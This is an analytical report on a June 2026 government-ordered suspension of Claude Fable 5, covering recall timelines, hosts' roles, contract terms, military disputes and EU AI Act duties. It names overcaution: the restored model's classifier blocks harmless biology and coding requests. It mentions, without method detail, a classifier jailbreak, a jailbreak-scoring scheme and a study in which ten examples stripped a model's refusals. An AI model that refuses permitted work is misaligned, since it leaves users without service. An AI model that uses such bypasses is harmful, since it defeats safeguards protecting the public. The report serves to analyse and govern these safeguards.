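| 9:59 pm | 4 h 38 min | Anthropic's API refuses Willison's request |
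| 4:25 am, 13 June | 11 h 4 min | Netlify reports that requests through its gateway are failing |

Willison's last successful request was a minute before the failure, so the time he lost API access is well established, but other customers may have lost access earlier or later. It is unclear why his access lasted more than an hour after Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic may have posted the notice before it had finished removing access, or cut customers off in stages.

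IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a Fortune report, based on a source familiar with Anthropic, that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. If the 90 minutes began when the letter arrived, Anthropic missed the deadline by about three hours. But they may have begun later, for instance after one of the calls in which chief executive Dario Amodei disputed the finding with senior officials.

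The companies that closed access, and the evidence for when they did so, differed by route:

| Route | Who closed access | Evidence of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | 9:59 pm for one customer |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, at Anthropic's request | AWS's notice at 9:26 pm |
| Google's Agent Platform | Probably Google | No public time found |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably Anthropic, which runs the model | No public time found |
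| GitHub Copilot | GitHub | Notice dated 12 June |
| Vercel's gateway | Vercel | Undated notice |
| Netlify's gateway | Anthropic | Requests failing by 4:25 am |
| GitLab's coding assistant | Anthropic, then GitLab removed the model from its services | Incident dated 13 June |

Anthropic most clearly needed help on Bedrock. AWS runs the model there in an account that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS announced the request within about four hours of the letter, but its notice doesn't establish when the last Bedrock customer lost access.

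Google was probably in the same position as AWS, because it also runs the model itself. Google's release notes record the launch of Fable 5 on 9 June but not its suspension or return. Anthropic's announcement of the return confirms that customers had lost access on Google Cloud and Foundry as well as AWS. By November, Anthropic's status page also listed some Claude models on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages itself. Anthropic could presumably withdraw those without waiting for Google.

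A gateway that only passes requests on has no copy of the model, so Anthropic did not need its cooperation to suspend Fable 5. GitHub suspended the model across Copilot on the same day, and Vercel told customers that it did not know whether access would return. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) reports Netlify's explanation that requests were failing because Anthropic had suspended the model.

Resellers that were slow to remove the model mainly inconvenienced their own customers. GitLab's *2026-06-13* (2026) reports that people who selected Fable in GitLab's chat got errors until the company removed the model from its services, though they could manually choose another model. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, had started a week-long rollout of Fable 5 on three clouds when the order arrived.

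### The return from 1 July

On 26 June the government approved the use of Mythos 5 by a limited set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day.

Cloud customers again depended on their hosts. AWS's security chief, Amy Herzog, announced in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Fable 5 would return to Bedrock the following day. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tested it there at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July. Its *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that requests through one US route worked, but a global route returned errors. In each of the five regions it tried, Classmethod also found that a newer endpoint responded that the model did not exist.

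One of those errors concerned a data retention setting, so the suspension may not have caused all the failures. But the test shows that a model can return to a host and still be missing from some of the host's endpoints.

Copilot also restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to a message from GitHub that traeai (2026) reposted. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that access was restored on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry soon after it returned on Anthropic's own services, but does not give a date for each.

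Other accounts give the wrong dates. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that the models came back after six days, with identity checks and restrictions based on nationality. However, The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) still described Anthropic as explaining the suspension on 23 June, 11 days after it began. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 "to users globally", it also mentioned no nationality checks.

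thenote.app's *Claude Fable 5 Global Access Restored* dates the end of the controls to 4 July and the return to 5 July. That can't be right either, because Willison quoted Anthropic's message about the lifting of the controls on 30 June, and Classmethod got an answer from the model on 1 July. The suspension lasted just over 18 days from the failure in Willison's log, or 19 by the calendar.

### The new classifier and the promised response times

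Anthropic fixed the bypass by training a new safety classifier. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic does not mention any change to the model's weights.

Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past a classifier should let through only these low-risk requests. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding an example of this.

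The new classifier flags more legitimate coding and debugging requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted. The update reduced one risk but made the model less useful to customers who had done nothing wrong. Still, a less capable answer from Opus 4.8 was better than losing Fable 5 altogether.

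Anthropic also proposed a system for scoring new jailbreaks. It was drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and the four criteria were still provisional:

| Criterion | What would score high |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak makes even experts significantly faster than existing tools do |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try |
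| Discoverability | People can already find it easily online |

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, because other models could do the same work. A technique would score high on at least the first and third criteria if it were easy and let anyone attack power grids in ways no other tool allowed.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately after confirming their severity. It also promised that a team would monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and opened a programme for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. Herzog called these commitments "SLAs", or service-level agreements, which normally set measurable targets. Anthropic's announcement sets no time limit for confirming a jailbreak's severity or finishing the fix, so a slow investigation would not break the promise.

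### Thought experiment: the same order on other routes

The June recall of Fable 5 depended heavily on where the model was running. In a hypothetical case where some customers were running it on their own premises on 12 June and others had copied its weights, a withdrawal that Anthropic began at 8:50 pm might not have reached either group.

| Where the model runs | What Anthropic could try | When the model would stop |
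|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine with a heartbeat like Google's | Refuse to approve the machine | About 9:20 pm |
| Air-gapped sealed machine | Ask the customer to switch it off, or wait for its key to expire | When the customer agrees or the key expires |
| Machine with copied weights | Contact or sue the holders it knows about | Possibly never |

Google documents its 30-minute heartbeat limit for on-site Gemini as an attestation check, not as a recall tool. The times in the table assume that Anthropic had a similar check, that its contracts let it use the check for a recall, and that no machine could bypass the check.

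A hospital with such a machine might also have been able to obey the order more precisely than Anthropic could. It knows who its employees are and may have their nationalities on file, so in principle it could have barred only the foreign nationals, if the government accepted that arrangement. The heartbeat would cut off everyone because it stops the whole machine.

A built-in expiry date would guarantee that the model on the air-gapped machine eventually stopped, but it might stop too late for the recall to have any effect there. If each key lasted 30 days and the customer had last renewed it on 1 June, the model would have kept running until 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned for everyone else.

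With renewals spread evenly over time, a machine would on average run for half the life of its key after a recall:

average delay = key lifetime ÷ 2

A one-week key would reduce the average from 15 days to three and a half. But someone would have to bring a new key to the machine every week, and a missed delivery would cut off a customer who had done nothing wrong. A customer who bought an air-gapped machine for emergencies might reasonably refuse those terms.

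If the weights had been copied, Anthropic could have asked hosts to stop selling access to the model. Stopping would still have helped against attackers who lacked the hardware to run it. Hosts of open-weight models already withdraw models for commercial reasons. Google scheduled 16 hosted models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, for retirement on 21 October 2026.

A fix for the jailbreak would have spread just as unevenly. Anthropic could have sent the new classifier to the connected machine and refused to approve the old software. Updating the air-gapped machine would have required a visit or a delivery. People with copied weights could have left the classifier out.

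### Was the recall worth its cost?

The benefit of a recall depends on what attackers lose. In June they probably lost little, if Anthropic's tests were accurate, because the weaker models that could do the same things stayed available. But officials had to decide before those tests were complete. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a class of harmful behaviour. If that jailbreak also gave attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, stopping the model in five hours could prevent attacks that a later fix could not undo.

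This is a good argument for being able to suspend a model quickly, but a weaker one for keeping it suspended for 18 days over a finding that other models could reproduce. Anthropic might have been able to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and leave the rest of Fable 5 running, but the order to suspend all access by foreign nationals ruled that out.

Customers complained instead that a government could cut them off from a model even if they had broken no rule. McCann (2026) points out in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region had no recourse during the suspension. Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, told McCann that a frontier model could now "go dark on a government's word". *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that other countries now have a strong reason to develop their own models or turn to suppliers in less restrictive countries.

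The lack of a settled procedure made this worse. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls that lack the biggest takeaway from the episode. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Customers could not have known in advance what such approval required or how long it would take.

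Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the legal process to be transparent, fair and based on technical facts. *Fable's Return and Fallout* also asked for a predictable process and warned that large companies might capture it. Publishing a standard of evidence and setting a deadline for review would address many of these concerns without slowing the first response.

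They would not remove the dependence. A government might still use a recall to put pressure on a developer or another country. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February, after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against use in mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. That dispute gives foreign customers a reason to worry that the June order had a political motive, though it does not show that it did.

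### How customers can prepare

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to start by finding every place where they used the suspended models. A company may know that its programmers use Claude but not that a sales platform uses it too. The firm also told companies to look for alternative model names and automatic fallbacks, and to check whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model. It recommended recording when access to each model ended and which model replaced it.

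Szabo advised planning for a second model in the contract. A gateway can make the change technically easier. Bilal, Zhou and colleagues promised in *Claude Fable 5 is now available on Databricks* that customers could replace Fable 5 with any other model without changing their application's code. That is a seller's claim about how the programs connect, and the replacement may still do the job less well. Databricks found Fable 5 about 20% more accurate than Opus 4.8 at answering questions from business documents.

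A company also may not be allowed to send its data to the substitute model. Greenberg Traurig suggested checking promises to customers, data-handling rules and industry regulations before switching. These checks may take a bank weeks, so it should approve and test the second model before the first one fails.

A second model helps only against disruptions that don't also affect it. Opus 4.8 was an adequate fallback in June because the order named only two other models. A model from another developer would also protect against problems at Anthropic, but a US developer is subject to the same government. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July.

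Suppose two suppliers each have a 2% chance of a long suspension in a given year (the percentages here are invented). If the suspensions are independent, the chance that both happen in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If half of each supplier's risk instead comes from government orders that would stop both at once, the chance of losing both is slightly more than 1%, about 25 times as high. A customer worried about government orders should therefore choose a second supplier under a different government, or a model it can run itself.

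An open-weight model on the customer's own machines gives the strongest protection, but the customer then has to install safety fixes itself.

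## What can contracts make resellers, hosts and customers do?

A developer can use contracts to forbid misuse, question customers and cut them off. A suspension clause can work well on the developer's own API, but it can be nearly useless when the model runs on another company's machines and the developer cannot detect a breach or switch off the service.

### Anthropic's standard terms

Businesses that buy Claude directly accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover these subjects:

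| Subject | What the terms provide |
|---|---|
| Use limits | The customer and its users must follow the Usage Policy and the list of supported countries |
| Resale | Only with Anthropic's express approval, though customers may build Claude into their own products |
| Information | The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests, including requests to verify its identity and use |
| Incident notice | The customer must promptly report a compromised account |
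| Logging | No duty on the customer to keep logs |
| Audit | No right for Anthropic to inspect the customer's systems |
| Updates | No clause, since Anthropic changes the model itself |
| Suspension | Anthropic may suspend service if it reasonably believes that the customer or a user has broken the rules |
| Termination | The customer loses access |
| Deletion | Each side must destroy the other's confidential information on request |

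Anthropic's terms require a customer to report a stolen API key, but they don't require it to report a user who writes malware. If a company that runs a coding app catches such a user, it can close the account without telling Anthropic. Anthropic could demand an explanation, but only if it already suspected something. The customer's duty to answer is the nearest thing to an audit right in these terms, and a customer can answer falsely. Large customers may negotiate different terms.

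A customer that Anthropic has suspended for misuse could use the deletion clause to ask it to destroy the customer's prompts and outputs, because these count as the customer's confidential information. The only exceptions are copies that Anthropic keeps to comply with the law and copies in automated backups. The clause therefore appears to conflict with Anthropic's practice of keeping flagged content for up to two years, unless another part of the agreement resolves this.

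The Usage Policy also contains duties that Anthropic can't easily check. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires the equipment to stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. Unlike the automatic shutdown in Google's on-site Gemini, this safeguard works only if the customer has built the equipment properly.

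### Suspension works faster than a lawsuit

Anthropic must give a customer 30 days' notice before ending a contract for breach, and the customer can use that time to fix the problem. Suspension has no waiting period, but Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

Suspending accounts without a waiting period helps against attackers but can hurt innocent customers. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off a legitimate company with more than 60 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reported that the suspension was apparently a false positive and that the company could appeal only through an online form. The cloud companies usually ask for an explanation before suspending a customer.

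A developer that wants compensation has to wait much longer. Under Anthropic's terms, the two sides first have 45 days to settle a dispute informally, and either may then take it to arbitration. The terms also limit most damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

Suppose a reseller pays Anthropic $1 million a year and saves $300,000 by not checking its customers. If Anthropic has a 10% chance of discovering this and wins the maximum amount, the reseller's expected cost is:

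0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

On those invented figures, the reseller would be better off skipping the checks, unless it feared losing access to Claude. For a business built on Claude, that loss could cost far more than the damages.

The limit doesn't apply if an outsider sues Anthropic over the customer's breach of the Usage Policy. Suppose one of the reseller's users attacks a hospital with malware that Claude wrote, and the hospital sues Anthropic. The reseller must defend Anthropic and cover whatever Anthropic owes, with no cap. An established company has good reason to fear such a bill, unlike a front company with no assets.

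### How use limits reach the next customer

A flow-down term requires a buyer to impose the same duty on its own customers. Developers have other ways to bind people who buy from someone else.

One method is a separate contract between the developer and the cloud company's customer. Anthropic (2024) had such terms for Claude on Google Cloud. It received usage figures, such as the volume of a customer's requests, but no prompts or outputs. AWS uses a similar method for Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that AWS's terms also require customers to accept Anthropic's commercial terms and Usage Policy. AWS can change or discontinue the service at any time, so either company could end a customer's access.

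Microsoft's Foundry terms for xAI's Grok models, by contrast, make xAI an "intended third-party beneficiary" of the rules in xAI's acceptable use policy. This lets xAI enforce those rules against customers who bought the model from Microsoft, though xAI would still have to find out that a customer had broken them.

Resellers can copy the developer's terms into their own. Carahsoft, which sells software to US government agencies, copied Anthropic's restrictions, including the ban on unapproved resale, into its 2025 terms. The business software company IPsoft instead requires its customers to follow terms that Google and Anthropic publish elsewhere. IPsoft says it is "obligated to notify" customers of these terms, which suggests that its suppliers imposed this duty.

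A new rule may take a long time to reach customers. Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software that includes other companies' AI models, delayed some changes in its 2025 terms until the customer renewed its subscription. It made exceptions for new features and updates needed for security or legal reasons. If a customer had just signed for three years, a change outside those exceptions could reach it almost three years late.

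Some rules are also hard to follow further down the resale chain. Anthropic forbids its customers to give access to anyone it has banned, but the Usage Policy doesn't explain how a reseller would find out who has been banned.

### One clause from Anthropic to a programmer

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that uses Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock, and a freelance programmer uses it to write ransomware. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids this, and the policy covers all of them:

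| Party | Has a contract with | Could it detect the ransomware? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AWS and the coding company | Not from the traffic | Question the coding company, or ask AWS to act |
| AWS | Anthropic and the coding company | Yes, through its classifiers and reviewers | Suspend the coding company |
| Coding company | AWS, Anthropic and the programmer | Yes, if it checks | Close the programmer's account |

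Anthropic wrote the rule but has the least evidence about whether anyone follows it. Its terms treat Bedrock customers as its own customers, so it has the right to suspend the coding company, but only AWS can carry out the suspension. AWS suspended access for every customer in June, when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. The agreement between the two companies is not public, so it is unclear whether AWS must also act when Anthropic complains about a single customer.

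AWS can see the breach, but its documented remedy is to suspend its customer, the coding company, which would cut off everyone who uses the coding assistant. The coding company could remove just the programmer, and would have the billing details to identify them. But it would lose a paying customer and might have to admit to AWS that its own checks had failed.

The programmer's contract is with the coding company. Even if the Usage Policy formally applies to the programmer, Anthropic would find it much easier to hold the coding company responsible, because that company agreed to Anthropic's terms and Anthropic knows how to contact it.

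News of the breach can also get lost between companies. Suppose the coding company notices 60% of such cases and reports half of those to AWS, and AWS passes on half of what it hears. Anthropic then learns of:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%

If the coding company sent the same reports directly to Anthropic, the figure would be 30%. A clause requiring customers to report serious misuse to the developer, which Anthropic's standard terms lack, would therefore be useful. It would work best if the report included the user's code, so that the developer could look for the same person elsewhere.

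### Section F: permission without access

Anthropic has given itself a much stronger right for Covered Models, which include Fable and Mythos. Under section F of its Service Specific Terms, the customer agrees that Anthropic may keep prompts and outputs and review them for safety. This overrides any zero data retention (ZDR) agreement the customer has with Anthropic.

The right extends to Bedrock and Google's platform, where Anthropic otherwise has no access to prompts or outputs. If Anthropic receives data from a cloud, it must handle the data on the customer's behalf under a data processing agreement. The customer must also confirm to the cloud company that it consents.

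Section F was still in the terms in November 2026, although by then AWS was reviewing Bedrock use itself. The coding company in the example has therefore given Anthropic permission to read the programmer's requests, but Anthropic has no way to read them. Google's addendum for its most advanced hosted models instead gives this permission to Google, which is able to read the requests.

Anthropic may have kept the clause from June, when it expected to receive the data. The clause could also be useful if AWS began sharing data again, because customers would already have agreed to Anthropic's part of the arrangement. AWS would probably need their consent as well. A bank that chose Bedrock to keep its prompts away from Anthropic should read both companies' terms.

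### A licence for weights on the customer's own machines

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, lets customers fine-tune models on its service and download the results. Its *Service Terms of Use* allow customers to run downloaded models in their own environment for "lawful purposes", including in commercial products. Some models come with additional terms from their developers.

Once the customer has downloaded the model, Thinking Machines cannot see a breach or stop the model. A stricter licence could require the customer to keep logs, admit an auditor, install updates and delete the weights when the contract ends. Some of these promises would be easier to check than others.

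An auditor could examine the logs and check which version was running on the customer's servers, but the customer could keep another copy on a disk that the auditor never saw. A customer could also certify that it had deleted the model and still keep a copy. The certificate would mainly help later, if the developer found a leaked copy, perhaps by its fingerprint, and used the certificate to show that the customer had lied.

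Such terms could still help with updates, because an honest customer would probably follow them. A bank that would otherwise postpone a safety fix for a year might install it within 30 days if the contract required it.

### How Claude reached the US military

Military use tests these contracts hardest. The work is secret, and the customer can make its own rules for suppliers.

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and AWS announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's data analysis software. The software ran on AWS machines, in an environment approved for secret information. An analyst who used Claude this way was Palantir's customer, and it is unclear whether Anthropic could read any of the analyst's prompts.

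Anthropic also signed a contract with the Pentagon itself in July 2025, as did Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents the news site obtained through a lawsuit. Each contract was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to warfighting, and to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that having companies forecast their own models' risks was a conflict of interest and that the public needed independent assessments.

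Anthropic's public Usage Policy bans the use of Claude for weapons targeting and battlefield management, but the company may agree to different limits with some government customers. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of a use the company might allow, and keeps the bans on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons.

The limits in Anthropic's defence contracts seem to have been looser than those in its public policy. According to a US appeals court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The public policy forbids many military uses that those two bans don't cover. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that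 US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The public policy would forbid that, but the defence contract may have allowed it if a person made the final decision.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's position is that it should be able to use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits from the company that made it. Anthropic wanted to keep its two bans in the contract. Bot Mutiny's summary of the court opinion gives most of these dates, all in 2026:

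| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, orders it to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | OpenAI reaches an agreement for classified networks |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude in Pentagon systems is a significant supply chain risk |
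| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in San Francisco rules against the Pentagon |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

There is a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Congress and the courts set limits on the armed forces, and voters can replace the government but not Amodei. The developer sees its power to switch off a model as oversight, but a military that depends on the model also has reason to worry about an unreliable supply if the developer can decide during a war that a mission breaks its rules.

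But legality may be too weak a limit. The Pentagon would usually be the first to judge whether its own use was lawful, and secrecy would make it hard for anyone else to check. Laws written before these models existed may also permit uses that few legislators considered, such as combining personal data that the government has bought.

The two courts disagreed partly because they were ruling on different designations. The Pentagon had used two separate legal designations, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The San Francisco judge called one "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The Washington court upheld the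 other under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Its majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

Anthropic argues in its petition that this ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) also reports the company's complaint that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company mainly warns that the government could punish American businesses for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

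The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. Until the court acts, the September ruling stands.

The Pentagon did not finish replacing Claude within the planned 180 days, which ended on 2 September. More than a week later, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was still under way. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished. The lawsuits may have contributed to the delay, but the delay suggests that even a customer that wants to drop a model can't always do so quickly.

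Anthropic's use limits gave it grounds to refuse a new contract but did not let it supervise the military's existing work with Claude. By refusing, Anthropic lost most of its influence over what the Pentagon does next. *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported on 1 May that companies including Google, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to put their AI on classified networks. The Pentagon listed eight companies in all and described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

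### OpenAI's terms for classified work

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but claims to have kept more technical control. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. It relies on several safeguards to enforce them:

| Safeguard | What it could do | What remains unclear |
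|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Let OpenAI run and update its own classifiers | Whose cloud it is, and whether OpenAI can cut off access by itself |
| OpenAI staff with security clearance | Let people who understand the model investigate problems | How much of the traffic they may read |
| Right to end the contract | Stop the service after a breach | How quickly the model would stop |

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes it, the company could detect some breaches without relying on the Pentagon to report them. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits more enforceable than Anthropic's, and that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these developers and gives no evidence for its account.

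The published wording is weaker than OpenAI's summary. The contract forbids the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, this clause imposes no restriction. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes can't loosen it. The published excerpt gives a date for one Pentagon directive, but not for the policies that require human control.

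OpenAI also argues that a cloud model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because the weapon would need to carry the model. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but less convincing for a system that picks targets in a data centre and sends them to whoever carries out the strike.

OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause on 2 March, after announcing the agreement. The new text bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. A simple promise to obey the law might have allowed tracking with purchased data. The clause applies only to deliberate tracking, so the Pentagon might argue that collecting information on Americans by accident did not break it. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

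Documents The Intercept obtained confirm part of OpenAI's account. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which run operations in the field. It also has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in Google's or xAI's documents, though it was still waiting for their agreements covering classified networks.

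The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI both replied that this came from drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, which is a reason to read its interpretation with some care. Still, the request shows that a customer with enough bargaining power may ask a developer to weaken the safeguards inside the model as well as the limits in the contract.

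### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time.

When Bloomberg News asked Amodei in June whether Claude had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. He also said a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

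Amodei's answer suggests that, more than three months after the strike, Anthropic could not tell whether the military had kept to the company's terms. It is not evidence either way about whether Claude helped choose the school. Palantir would know more about what its software did, and the Pentagon would know most, but both have a stake in the conclusion.

A contract could have required the Pentagon to tell a cleared Anthropic employee whenever the military investigated a strike in which Claude had been used. The employee could then have checked whether the model had made a mistake that Anthropic needed to correct. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to do this for its own models, but the government redacted the section of its contract that would probably show whether they can.

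## What does the law require when another company holds the model?

In the European Union, a developer keeps its legal duties for a model after another company starts running it, but those duties don't give the developer access to the logs or control of the machines. The companies that build and use products based on the model must therefore do most of the work of monitoring particular uses and reporting accidents. American law requires less. Two state laws require developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report some incidents, and the federal commitments of September 2026 are voluntary.

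### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as Claude or Gemini, can do many different tasks. An AI system is a product that uses a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The Act calls the company responsible for either one its "provider", so "system builder" here means the company that puts a system on the market. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

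Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give those who build systems with the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

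These duties apply however the model reaches its users. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can put a model on the EU market through an API, a cloud service or a public download, or by copying it onto a customer's infrastructure. The developer of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing the risks for as long as the model is available or in use. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

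Anthropic therefore remains responsible for Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock, although only AWS can read the traffic there. The Act has no separate duties for a company that only hosts another company's general-purpose model. If Anthropic needs information from AWS to assess a risk, it has to secure that information by contract.

A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the places where others may distribute or use the model. If another company builds the model into a system and sells it there anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties.

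An open licence exempts a developer from some of the paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. Kimi K3's licence probably wouldn't qualify as open anyway, because it requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. Under the guidelines, a licence isn't open if some commercial uses need separate permission.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and the gas supply, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed most of these rules but not the duties of model developers.

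| Rules | Articles | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model developers | 53 and 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for model developers | 101 | 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems | 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026, on paper |
| Corrective action, cooperation between companies, deployers' duties | 20, 25 and 26 | 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

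Articles 72 and 73 formally apply already, because the Omnibus did not change their start date. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so system builders probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

Some high-risk systems may remain outside the Act for much longer. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, the Act will apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which have to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

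### When does fine-tuning make a customer the developer?

A company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Very few customers come close. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training text. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens. Without changing the model's size, a customer would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach a third. An insurer that trains it three times over on 5,000 letters of 500 tokens each uses:

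3 × 5,000 × 500 = 7.5 million tokens

The threshold is about 670,000 times as high.

Compute is a poor measure of lost safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, so a customer can make a model much more dangerous while staying far below the threshold. The guidelines could still cover such a case, because they call the one-third test "indicative" and also mention changes in systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible and says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third. A customer who removes refusals with a small dataset would probably rely on the FAQ.

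If the customer doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. A company that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes. But if the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties for the modified version.

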